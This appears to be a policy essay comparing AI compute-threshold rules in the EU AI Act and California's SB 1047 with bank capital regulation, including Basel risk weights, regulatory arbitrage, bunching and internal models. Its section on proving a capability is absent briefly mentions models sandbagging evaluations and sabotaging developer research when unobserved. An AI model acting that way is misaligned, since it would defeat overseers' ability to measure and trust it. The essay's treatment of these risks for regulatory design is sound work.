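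**Automatic expiry** forces a decision by a set date. If the duties lapse when nobody decides, developers gain by stalling, but if a stricter line takes effect instead, they have a reason to help the regulator produce a better one. A law could, for example, set the line at 10^26 for 2027, 3.3 × 10^25 for 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 for 2029, unless the regulator published evidence for a different figure. Basel also phased in its output floor on a timetable, from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028.

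| Method | Who moves the line | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A legislature or agency that accepts the advice | Months for the advice, often longer for the law | Nobody has to follow it |
| Delegated act | A regulator, subject to a veto | Months | The regulator can put off unpopular changes |
| Line tied to the frontier | A formula | Every quarter, for example | Capable models lose their duties as others grow |
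| Automatic expiry or a schedule | The law itself, unless the regulator intervenes | On a fixed date | The built-in rate may be wrong |

Lowering the threshold on a schedule would keep it in line with capability, but the regulator would have a growing number of models to oversee. The median forecast is that 117 released models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2027, with about 48 more the following year. A regulator could manage that many only if the duties at the lower threshold needed little of its attention, such as standard security measures that developers apply without a case-by-case decision, or if it could quickly exempt plainly harmless models.

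## What is lost when unequal risks are treated alike

A rule is coarse to the degree that it treats unequal risks alike. Wherever a regulator draws a line between classes of models, firms with very different risks can end up in the same class and have the same duties. Near the line, a tiny difference in risk can bring a large difference in duties. Banks have responded to both effects of coarse rules for decades.

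### One weight for every company loan

Basel I gave nearly all company loans a risk weight of 100%. Suppose a bank makes two loans of 100 million each, one to a solid company and one to a shaky company that pays more interest. The profit figures below are net of funding costs and average losses.

| | Safer loan | Riskier loan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | 0.8 million | 1.6 million |
| Capital under Basel I | 8 million | 8 million |
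| Return on that capital | 10% | 20% |
| Capital the bank itself considers prudent | 3 million | 12 million |
| Return on prudent capital | 27% | 13% |

By the bank's own estimate of the risks, the safer loan is the better business, but Basel I reverses the ranking. If the bank sells the safer loan and makes a second risky one, its return on required capital rises from 15% to 20%. The total capital required is still 16 million, but the amount the bank considers prudent rises from 15 million to 24 million.

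*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a 1999 review for the Basel Committee by Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, describes this swap as the oldest form of regulatory capital arbitrage, the practice of exploiting the gap between a loan's real risk and its official weight. By the 1990s many banks preferred securitization. They moved pools of safer loans to separate companies, which sold securities to investors, and the banks promised to cover the first losses. A bank that guaranteed the first 3 million of losses on a pool of 100 million needed 3 million of capital instead of 8 million, though it might still bear nearly all the likely losses.

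By March 1998 the ten largest American bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, excluding mortgages. Average capital ratios at major banks in the rich countries had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, but arbitrage made it harder to know how much safer the banks were. Jackson and colleagues found no reliable evidence on whether capital rules had increased risk-taking overall, and they stressed that banks also securitize loans for other reasons.

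Some of this arbitrage merely corrected the rule, since 8 million was too much for the safer loan. According to the abstract of *Credit Card Securitization and Regulatory Arbitrage*, banks may avoid capital requirements either because a different contract is more efficient or because they are abusing the public safety net. But arbitrage corrected only the excess, because banks had good reason to avoid the extra 5 million on the safer loan and no reason to add the missing 4 million on the riskier one.

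Later studies of mortgages partly fit the pattern. *Does regulatory capital arbitrage, reputation, or asymmetric information drive securitization?* (2005) found that the mortgages lenders sold defaulted less often than those they kept. Capital arbitrage would produce this result, but so would lenders' efforts to protect their reputation with investors. Agarwal, Chang and Yavas (2012), in *Adverse selection in mortgage securitization*, found that lenders also tended to sell the safer loans among prime mortgages made from 2004 to 2007, but found no clear pattern among subprime ones.

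The evidence of motive is better for conduits, the off-balance-sheet companies through which commercial banks securitized $1.3 trillion of assets before the financial crisis. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) showed that banks structured their guarantees to reduce capital requirements, while investors could still recover losses from the banks. Banks with less capital did this more.

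Basel II's rating-based weights divided assets more finely, but banks could still choose among assets that shared a weight. Efing (2016), in *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework*, studied every asset-backed security that German banks held between 2007 and 2012. Among securities with the same weight, an extra percentage point of yield nearly doubled the chance that a bank close to the 8% minimum capital ratio would buy a security. Banks with ratios above 17% showed no such preference. The securities chosen by banks near the minimum promised about four times the return on required capital and later performed worse.

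Efing concedes that this is a correlation, but arbitrage is the more likely explanation. If weakly capitalized banks made these purchases because they like risk, a low leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, should also predict them, and it didn't.

### Government bonds at zero

The costliest coarse risk class may be the one governments created for their own debt. EU rules gave a 0% risk weight to bonds that any member state issued in its own currency, so a bank could hold German or Greek bonds without any risk-based capital. Once the debt crisis began, the Greek bonds paid more.

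Acharya and Steffen (2014), in *The “Greatest” Carry Trade Ever?*, studied the listed banks in Europe's stress tests. Between March and December 2010, while the gap between Spanish and German yields widened, banks inside and outside the crisis countries bought more Spanish and Italian debt. Because detailed holdings were available for only five dates, the paper also measured how each bank's share price moved with government bond prices. Large banks and banks with little capital were the most exposed to the crisis countries. European banks' shares lost 40% of their value on average in 2011, although government bonds were only part of the reason.

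Banks had reasons besides the zero weight to buy these bonds. Governments in trouble may press their own banks to lend to them. Acharya and Steffen found that, within the crisis countries, banks that had received bailouts were more exposed to those countries' debt, which is consistent with such pressure. But it cannot easily explain why banks in Britain or Sweden would hold Spanish debt. American banks, which did not benefit from the zero weights, showed no similar exposure, but they also differed from European banks in many other ways.

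A zero risk weight is a special case because it leaves no risk-based capital to absorb a mistake. A bank that underestimates a company's risk still holds 8 million in such capital against a 100 million loan, but it held none against 100 million of Greek bonds. Only a leverage ratio would require capital against those bonds, 3 million if it were set at 3%. Governments also had a reason to keep the weight at zero, because it helped them borrow.

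### Gathering below a line

Under Basel I, banks could also reduce their required capital by keeping loans just under a maturity boundary. A loan to a bank outside a group of mostly rich countries had a risk weight of 100% if it ran for more than a year and 20% if it ran for less, so shortening it from 13 months to 11 reduced the required capital by four-fifths. Maturity made no difference for loans to banks inside the group. Jackson and colleagues compared countries with equal credit ratings and found that short-term lending was more concentrated in those outside the group.

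Economists call the gathering of firms just below a limit bunching. The best-measured case comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave American banks with more than $10 billion in assets a new consumer regulator, a cap on debit-card fees and yearly stress tests. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, used quarterly data on banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets for about five years before and after the act. The share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. The share of banks just under the line that crossed it and stayed above it for a year fell from 15% to 7%. The distribution did not shift this way between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

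Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used the size of the bunch to estimate what the rules cost. Consider a bank that is indifferent between shrinking to the threshold and accepting the rules. If its preferred size is *k* times the threshold, the cost of crossing, as a share of yearly profit, is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{1+\ln k}{k}.$$

They estimated *τ* separately for each threshold from banks' quarterly assets between mid-2010 and mid-2018, using banks with $3 billion to $40 billion for the lower threshold and banks above $40 billion for the higher one. Crossing $10 billion cost 0.41% of profit, which puts the indifferent bank at about $11 billion. Crossing $50 billion, where the act added stricter capital and liquidity rules, cost a further 0.11%. A bank with $50 billion in assets therefore paid about $4.2 million a year for both. Using the same method,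 they found no costs at these sizes before the act, and banks did not cluster just below $20 billion or $40 billion, round numbers with no legal meaning. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half and the cost at $50 billion nearly disappeared.

Some banks gave up 9% of their size to avoid a cost of less than half a percent of profit, because a firm loses little by ending slightly below its preferred size. In surveys, banks estimated their own costs at much higher figures, from 1.8% to 9.9% of profit. AI regulators may therefore learn more from what developers do near a threshold than from what they say about the burden.

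### Coarseness in AI rules

A developer gains no legal advantage from making a model safer than its class requires. If two models are each trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer of one removes dangerous virology from its training data, the EU AI Act still presumes that both pose systemic risk. The safer model may be cheaper to bring into compliance, since the Act requires developers to mitigate whatever risks remain, but a default with fixed safeguards would remove even that saving. Customers, courts and reputation give developers other reasons to be careful. But customers also often pay for the abilities that make a model more dangerous, such as finding software flaws or working for days without supervision.

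California's safety-framework duty does not cover models below the lowest compute threshold, however capable they are. Bank capital rules left a similar gap when they required no capital against certain government bonds, however risky. The leverage ratio narrowed that gap by requiring banks to hold capital against all their assets, and requiring large developers to report incidents for every model would serve the same purpose.

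A developer near the threshold gains by staying below it, and could give up little capability. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, five weeks of progress make up for a training run that is 10% smaller. Bunching just below a threshold is harder to defend for AI than for banks. Liberty Street Economics points out that bunching among banks could be a benefit, because very large banks endanger the financial system. But a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is about as dangerous as one trained with 10^26, so the public loses the safeguards with little reduction in risk.

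It would be hard to repeat the New York Fed's test at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP using published figures. The test had 384 observations of banks just below the line, and banks report their assets every quarter. Far fewer AI models have come near either line, and outsiders have had to estimate the compute of many of them. Even an estimate within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts could place a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, which is enough to hide a cluster of models just below the line.

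McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP does not measure bunching either, because it does not show how close the models came to the line. More efficient training could produce the same result without any intent to avoid the law. Anthropic has also proposed a lower federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would be odd if it were trimming its training runs to escape regulation.

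With better data, a regulator could tell whether developers are avoiding the threshold or simply training more efficiently. If they are avoiding it, models should cluster just below the threshold, with a gap just above it, starting around the time the law takes effect. If they are training more efficiently, models should fall below 5 × 10^25 as readily as below 10^26. In California, developers with less than $500 million in revenue make a useful comparison, since they are exempt from the heavier duties anyway and have less to gain from staying below the threshold. Regulators would need to know the training compute of models below the threshold, which developers do not have to report.

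### More classes, sliding scales and phased duties

American bank regulators have tried replacing one large step with several smaller ones. From 2020, they replaced the single $50 billion threshold with four categories, with size thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion and a separate category for banks of global importance. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that bunching faded just below $50 billion and appeared just below $100 billion. It was weaker below $250 billion, where the rules mostly tighten existing requirements instead of adding new ones. Banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often as before. Too few banks crossed the higher thresholds in either period to show a change.

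Smaller steps seem to cause less bunching at each step, but the formula from Alvero and colleagues suggests that the total may not fall. A single step that costs 0.4% of profit leads banks that would have been up to about 10% above the line to stay below it. Four steps of 0.1% each do the same to banks that would have been up to about 5% above each of four lines. If banks are spread evenly in proportional terms, twice as many hold back, each by half as much, so the total stays about the same. Smaller steps would still help with AI, because a developer that stopped just short of one of four equal steps would escape a quarter of the duties instead of all of them.

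The American reform also loosened the rules, so it is an imperfect test of sorting banks into finer classes. Banks between $50 billion and $100 billion lost most of their extra requirements. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, was in the least strict of the four categories.

Finer risk classes can also give firms new categories to target. In 2001, American regulators cut the risk weight on privately issued securitization tranches from 100% to 20% for those rated AAA or AA, and to 50% for those rated A. *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2017) found that the large bank holding companies most active in securitization then increased their holdings of the highly rated tranches, while smaller ones changed little. Lower weights are supposed to encourage banks to hold safer assets, so the increase was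 a problem only because many of the ratings were wrong.

Each additional threshold gives firms something else to dispute. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, notes that once Congress sets a threshold, firms lobby over where it should be. In American bank law, the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists changes at $500 million, $1 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion in assets, all below the Dodd-Frank thresholds. A new AI agency with six compute thresholds could spend its first years defending them instead of examining models.

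A sliding scale removes the steps between tiers. Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor whom Liberty Street Economics quotes, compared capital requirements that rise with a bank's size to a progressive tax. Most AI duties cannot rise smoothly, but a few can, such as the hours of outside testing. A law might require 100 hours for each 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need 5,000. But the exact amount of compute would then matter at every point on the scale. With a single threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a 30% error in measuring that model's compute would not affect its obligations. On the sliding scale, the same error would change the required testing by 1,500 hours. A sliding scale therefore gives up most of an advantage that Arnold and Bernardo see in compute thresholds, which is that developers usually know which side they are on because models differ by orders of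 magnitude.

Duties can also phase in over time. Dodd-Frank required stress tests only after a bank had been above $10 billion for four quarters in a row, so a brief crossing did not count. A grace period makes less sense for a model, whose training compute never falls and which may do most of its harm in its first year. It suits tasks that are hard to organize quickly, such as a first audit, but not the protection of model weights, which has to be ready before the weights exist. Security duties should instead phase in early, with cheap measures starting well below the main threshold.

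Arnold and Bernardo suggest defining separate duties separately, and argue that moving a threshold is often a poor way to relieve the firms it burdens most. They prefer tiered requirements, carve-outs and exemptions, such as one for a model that has not added to a particular risk after months of use. For AI, two or three compute lines about a factor of ten apart, with light duties at the lowest, would probably capture most of the benefit of graduated duties. Developers could place most models in a tier without dispute, and a model that fell below one line could still face the duties attached to a lower one. Adding more lines would do little for a developer whose model is much safer than others with the same compute, because they sort models by the same imperfect measure, so that developer needs a regulator willing to consider evidence about the model itself.

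## How a firm earns permission to use its own assessment

A law that lets a developer prove its model is much safer than its compute suggests must settle who judges the proof, how strong it has to be, and which duties apply until there is a decision. Basel rules settle all of this in detail for the internal ratings-based approach (IRB). The closest AI rules are far shorter, and most leave the decision to the developer.

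### What a bank has to show

A bank that wants to use IRB carries the burden of proof from start to finish. Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, it must demonstrate to its supervisor that its rating system ranks borrowers correctly and measures their risk reliably, both when it applies and for as long as it uses the method. Until the supervisor agrees, the standard weights apply. The main conditions are these:

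- The bank must have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years, and the ratings must play an essential part in its lending decisions as well as its capital calculations.
- To estimate how often borrowers default, it needs at least five years of data that include good and bad years. To estimate how much it loses when a company defaults, it needs seven.
- At least once a year, it must compare the default rate it predicted for each grade with the actual rate. If defaults stay above the prediction, it must raise its estimates.
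- It must add a margin of conservatism to its estimates, and the margin must be larger where the data are poorer.
- Someone who does not stand to benefit from a loan must make or approve its rating.

A bank also may not use its own estimates only where they lower its capital requirement. In the earlier example, the two loans together need 16 million of capital under the standard weight and 15 million by the bank's own estimates. If the bank could use its own estimate of 3 million for the safer loan and the standard 8 million for the riskier one, it would need only 11 million. The Basel Committee therefore expects a bank that adopts IRB for some of its company loans to extend it to the rest, on a timetable that the supervisor accepts. The bank may return to the standard weights only with approval and in extraordinary circumstances, such as the sale of much of that business.

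The supervisor approves a rating system rather than each rating, so one decision can cover many thousands of loans, and those loans keep producing evidence about whether the system works. An AI regulator would have a few dozen models to judge, and most would be obsolete before they had a three-year record. It could still approve a developer's methods based on how well the developer had predicted its own models' abilities. For example, the developer could file a forecast of each model's test scores before training, and the regulator could compare it with the results. A good record would show that the developer understands how its models improve, but not that its tests measure danger.

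### The EU's rebuttal procedure

The closest AI counterpart to an IRB application is in the EU's AI Act, where a public authority decides and the normal duties apply until it does. The European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces the procedure. A developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must make this argument when it notifies the Commission of the model, and that notification can be due before training has started.

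A developer's easiest argument is that its model is behind the frontier. The Commission treats the Act's comparison with the most advanced models as a moving standard, so the developer has to show that its model is comparatively weak, which is much easier than showing that it is harmless. For a new model no better than Llama 3.1, benchmark scores alone would probably be enough. Because the standard is relative, the Commission may end up releasing models from obligations when they are as dangerous as ever.

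The European Commission's guidelines make the test harder to pass in other ways. The developer's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer also cannot leave the systemic-risk class by pointing to safeguards such as filters and monitoring. These help it meet the duties of the class, but in the Commission's view the underlying risk remains. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

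The Commission must send the developer a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file before rejecting its argument. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and a slow review is worse for the developer than for the Commission. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the evidence turns out to be incomplete or misleading. The Commission can also designate the same model later on other grounds. Since August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to access and evaluate models, so it can check a developer's test results itself.

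The rules on reassessment have a gap. If the Commission designated a model individually, the developer can request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 contains no such right for a model that is in the class because of its compute. Yet under a moving standard, nearly every model will eventually fall behind the most advanced ones, and its developer will then have a better argument than it had at notification.

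It is unclear whether any developer has used the procedure. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the arguments it receives or its decisions on them. A model's absence from the list would prove little, since its compute might be below the threshold or its developer might not offer it in the EU. Enforcement is also new. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and expected developers to have already checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria.

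### California's self-granted exemption

An early draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was later vetoed, let developers excuse themselves through a "limited duty exemption". Under this version, dated June 5, 2024, a developer qualified if it could give reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, and the developer had to leave a safety margin.

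A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected the model to be no more capable than one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another exempt model. Otherwise, it could claim the exemption after training, based on its own tests. Either way, it certified its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The office could issue guidance and publish summaries of its findings, but it could not grant or refuse an exemption. For a claim made after training, the developer could file the certificate up to 30 days after releasing the model.

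The exemption therefore let a developer proceed without anyone's approval. The threat of perjury deters lying but does little to prevent overconfidence, which is the more likely fault in a company that has just spent $100 million on a model. The draft gave some protection against careless claims by making an exemption invalid if the developer had ignored a risk, or a weakness in its tests, that a comparable developer or a standards body had already identified. But the state would have had to prove this in court, probably after the model was in use.

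Honest mistakes made before training were a bigger problem. A developer that wrongly exempted a model stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the normal duties. Those duties included protecting the weights and being able to shut the model down during training, so a dangerous model could have gone through its whole training run without either safeguard.

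Comparing each new model with the last exempt one could also let errors build up. If tests could not detect an improvement of 3%, a developer could exempt ten successive models, each 3% more capable than the one before, and the last would be about 34% more capable than the original.

The exemption disappeared in one of four rounds of amendments between June 20 and August 22, and no reason appears in the bill's successive texts. It may have been dropped because the rest of the bill had made it less useful. The California Legislature's final version required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. A developer whose model is obviously harmless would have to do little to meet a duty of reasonable care. The June draft had also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few of the covered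 companies would have struggled to comply.

### Comparison with an assessed model

The EU's Code of Practice offers a narrower form of relief. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers who sign the Code already have less administrative work than those who prove compliance in other ways. A signatory may also treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks. The reference model has normally gone through the Code's full risk assessment with acceptable results. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no difference between the two that would increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk, but its other duties remain.

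Relying on a reference model's assessment suits a developer that releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Because the reference model has normally had a full assessment, small errors are less likely to build up than under SB 1047. But if that assessment was wrong, every model that relies on it inherits the error, and the relief removes the outside testers who might have noticed.

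| | IRB | EU Article 52 | SB 1047, June 2024 draft | EU Code, similar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm must show | Its rating system measures risk reliably | The model is behind the most advanced ones, or otherwise poses no systemic risk | The model has no hazardous capability, with a safety margin | The model is no riskier than an assessed one |
| Who decides | The bank's supervisor | The European Commission | The developer | The developer, which explains its reasoning to the AI Office |
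| What applies until then | Standard weights | All systemic-risk duties | All the bill's duties | The Code's full requirements |
| What the firm gains | Capital based partly on its own estimates | Release from the systemic-risk duties | Release from most duties | No outside evaluation for that risk |

Among the AI rules, only the EU's Article 52 has an outside decision-maker, as IRB does. None has an equivalent of IRB's yearly comparison of predictions with outcomes, which is the main reason a bank supervisor can trust a bank's figures.

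### Proving that a capability is absent

The main objection to an own-assessment track for AI is that nobody can prove a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose that testers ask a model to break into a well-defended network *n* times and it fails every time. With 95% confidence, its true success rate *q* satisfies

$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 failed attempts, the success rate is probably below 1%. But if the true rate is 0.5%, testers still have a 22% chance of seeing 300 failures in a row, and an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also depends on the attacker having no better tools than the testers and on the model not sandbagging.

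Banks have a milder version of this problem with borrowers that rarely default. If a bank has made 200 loans to very solid companies and seen no defaults in five years, a yearly default rate of up to about 0.3% is still consistent with its record. BIS (2026) publishes separate guidance on validating such portfolios. A bank can pool its data with other banks and wait years for more, whereas an AI developer has to decide about a model within weeks or months.

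One reply is that a regulator needs a safety margin, not proof that the capability is absent. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. The developer shows that the model fails at tasks so much easier than the dangerous one that no plausible improvement would close the gap. Suppose experts think that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a specialist 40 hours, and that better tools and further fine-tuning might quadruple the length of the tasks it can complete. The developer would then have to show that the model fails at 10-hour tasks. A model that completed 15-hour tasks would remain subject to the default tier, even though it is far from the dangerous level. As with the margin of conservatism in IRB, the margin should be wider where the tests are worse. Testers can also fine-tune the model on the task itself, which makes it harder for the model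 to fail deliberately.

Inability arguments work well for weak models but stop working as models approach the dangerous level, when permission would be most valuable. They also depend on choices that developers now make privately. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. A regulator that grants permission should go further and agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the passing score before testing starts, so that a developer cannot stop at the first convenient result.

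Regulators could also accept good safeguards instead of requiring that a model lack a capability. The June draft of SB 1047 did this outside the exemption by letting a developer's safety protocol rely on safeguards strong enough to prevent unreasonable risk. This approach is compatible with the Commission's refusal to count safeguards when it classifies a model. A regulator could keep a capable model in its high tier but let the developer replace a standard safeguard with one of its own that works as well. IRB separates risk and protection in a similar way. A bank gives each borrower one grade for default risk, whatever the terms of the loan, and then accounts for collateral when it estimates its loss. Safeguards are also easier to test than the absence of a capability, because a red team can attack a filter directly and count how often it gets through. The approach cannot help a developer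 that publishes its model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

A regulator could also grant permission only for risks that developers can test. The Basel Committee does not allow IRB for shares, and it bars banks from using their own loss estimates for other banks and large companies, which default too rarely for a bank to estimate those losses well. For AI, cyber ranges and trials with biology graduates provide reasonably direct evidence about hacking and about help for amateurs with weapons, so a developer could earn permission for those risks. There is no comparable test of whether a model would sabotage its developer's research when it believed nobody was watching, so the standard safeguards against that risk should stay in place even for a developer with an excellent record on the others.

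## What banks save by using their own models

A bank with permission to use IRB can sometimes halve the capital it needs for a loan. If it lends 100 million to a company with no credit rating, the standard risk weight is 100% and the bank needs 8 million of capital. If the bank estimates that 0.25% of such companies default each year, the Basel II formula gives a weight of about 49%, and the bank needs roughly 4 million. The saving is justified if that estimate is right, but most of it is unjustified if the true rate is 1%.

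### The formula and its inputs

Banks don't really use their own models to set capital. They supply some of the inputs, and the formula belongs to the regulators. Under the foundation version of IRB, a bank estimates only how often its company borrowers default. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much it loses when they do and how much they will owe at that point. The required capital for each unit lent is

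$$K = \left[ LGD \times N\!\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\; G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \times LGD \right] \times \frac{1 + (M - 2.5)\,b}{1 - 1.5\,b},$$

and the risk weight is *K* multiplied by 12.5, which undoes the 8% minimum ratio. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution (the area under the bell curve to the left of a point) and *G* is its inverse. The other symbols are as follows:

- *PD*, the probability of default, is the average share of similar borrowers that default in a year.
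- *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover, measured for a bad economy.
- *M* is the loan's maturity in years. Longer loans need more capital because the borrower has more time to deteriorate, and *b* sets how much more. It equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 ln *PD*)².
- *R*, the correlation, measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. For large companies it is very nearly 0.12 + 0.12*e*^(−50 *PD*), so it falls from 24% for the safest to 12% for the weakest, which more often fail for reasons of their own.
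- 0.999 is the confidence level, which stands for the worst year in a thousand.

*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) bases the formula on the idea that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The value of those assets depends partly on the economy and partly on the company's own luck. In a large pool of small loans, the luck averages out, which leaves the economy as the only source of risk. The formula calculates how many borrowers would default in an economy so bad that it occurs once in a thousand years.

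For the loan in the example, *PD* is 0.25%, *LGD* is 45% and *M* is 2.5 years. The correlation is 22.6%, and the default rate in the terrible year is 6.4%, about 26 times the average. At a 45% loss rate, the bank would lose 2.89% of what it lent. The formula subtracts the average yearly loss of 0.11%, which the bank should cover from provisions, and multiplies the remaining 2.77% by a maturity factor of 1.43. The resulting capital requirement is 3.96% of the loan, or 3.96 million, which is equivalent to a risk weight of 49.5%. The 1.06 multiplier that the Committee added to Basel II raises the requirement to 4.2 million. The figures below leave out the multiplier.

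| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.7% | 2.4 million |
| 0.25% | 49.5% | 4.0 million |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | 5.6 million |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.4 million |
| 2% | 114.9% | 9.2 million |

The modelled weight passes the standard 100% at a default probability of about 1.3%, so a bank with weak borrowers would need more capital under IRB than under the standard weights. The weight is proportional to the loss rate, so a bank that could justify an *LGD* of 30% instead of 45% would cut it from 49.5% to 33%. For the same loan, the weight would also rise with maturity, from 35% at one year to 74% at five.

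Regulators' choices affect the result at least as much as the bank's estimates do. At a 99% confidence level, the loan would need only about 1.5 million of capital. The Committee chose 99.9% partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates, so the formula has some protection against honest mistakes, but less against errors that are all in the same direction.

The formula is also crude because it assumes that the bank is well diversified and sets the capital for a loan without regard to what else the bank has lent. A bank whose borrowers are all shipping companies gets the same weights as one that lends across the whole economy. The Committee accepted this because a formula that accounted for each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Supervisors are supposed to deal with concentrated lending separately.

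### The savings regulators measured

The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) covers banks in 31 countries and includes some data from earlier American and German exercises. Large banks in the study were diversified and internationally active, and had more than €3 billion of core capital. The G10 group consisted of the Committee's 13 member countries, and the European group overlapped with it.

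| Bank group | Standardized, against Basel I | Foundation IRB, against Basel I | Advanced IRB, against Basel I | Foundation IRB, against standardized | Advanced IRB, against foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G10, large | +1.7% | –1.3% | –7.1% | –13.3% | –5.1% |
| G10, smaller | –1.3% | –12.3% | –26.7% | –8.1% | –6.6% |
| European, large | –0.9% | –3.2% | –8.3% | –13.5% | –6.8% |
| European, smaller | –3.0% | –16.6% | –26.6% | –12.4% | –6.7% |
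| Other countries, large | +1.8% | –16.2% | –29.0% | –20.6% | –7.3% |
| Other countries, smaller | +38.2% | +11.4% | –1.0% | –19.9% | –11.0% |

The last two columns compare the same banks under two methods, so only they measure what a bank saves by moving from one method to the next. The first three columns cover different banks under each method. For large G10 banks, foundation IRB required 13.3% less capital than the standard weights, and advanced IRB required another 5.1% less than foundation. Together, the two steps suggest a saving of about 18%, although the banks in the two comparisons were not all the same.

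That is much less than the half saved on the example loan, because the totals include capital for other risks, such as fraud and system failures, and many borrowers are weaker than the company in the example. Foundation IRB gave a lower requirement than the standard weights for only 65% of the G10 banks that calculated both. The figures are also less reliable because banks made their estimates in mild economic conditions, which probably made borrowers look safer, and took less care over calculations for methods they didn't plan to use.

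Mortgages accounted for the largest part of the fall from Basel I, under both the standard weights and IRB. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) reports that the median bank in its sample estimated a default probability of 0.76% for ordinary home loans and a loss rate of 17% on loans that default. In the mortgage version of the formula, which fixes the correlation at 15% and ignores maturity, those figures give a risk weight of about 18%, compared with Basel II's standard weight of 35%. The loss rates would be lower without a regulatory minimum of 10%, since many banks' accounting estimates are below it.

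### How much of the saving reflects lower risk

A saving can be legitimate, since a single risk weight for unrated companies will be too high for the safest of them. But banks make the estimates themselves and benefit when they are low, and four studies have tested whether this affects the estimates.

The most direct evidence comes from Germany, where Basel II took effect in 2007. German banks moved their loans to IRB one portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some company loans under IRB and others still under the standard weights. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) uses loan-level data to compare the banks' estimated default probabilities with actual default rates. It found that actual default rates for loans under IRB were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated, but found no such gap for loans under the standard weights, where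 the estimates did not affect capital.

A bank that makes an error of that size, estimating 0.5% when the true figure is 1%, holds 5.6 million against the loan instead of 7.4 million, about a quarter too little. This shortfall is larger than the average saving in the 2006 study, though it applies to one kind of loan in one country.

Even if the financial crisis raised defaults beyond anything a reasonable bank would have predicted, it hit both sets of loans, so it can't easily explain why only the estimates that affected capital were too low. Behn and his co-authors also found that loans made under IRB carried higher interest rates despite their lower risk weights. The lenders apparently knew these borrowers were riskier and charged them for it. The two sets of loans were not random samples, so some of the difference may come from which portfolios the banks moved to IRB first.

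*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) covers 115 banks in 21 rich countries. Mariathasan and Merrouche measured each bank's risk-weighted assets as a share of its total assets, before and after its supervisor approved IRB. The share fell after approval, even when they controlled for the kinds of loans on the balance sheet and for differences in national rules. The reform was meant to lower weights for safe loans, so a fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation. But the fall was larger at banks with little capital and in countries with weak supervision, and neither should matter if the models simply reflected how safe the loans were.

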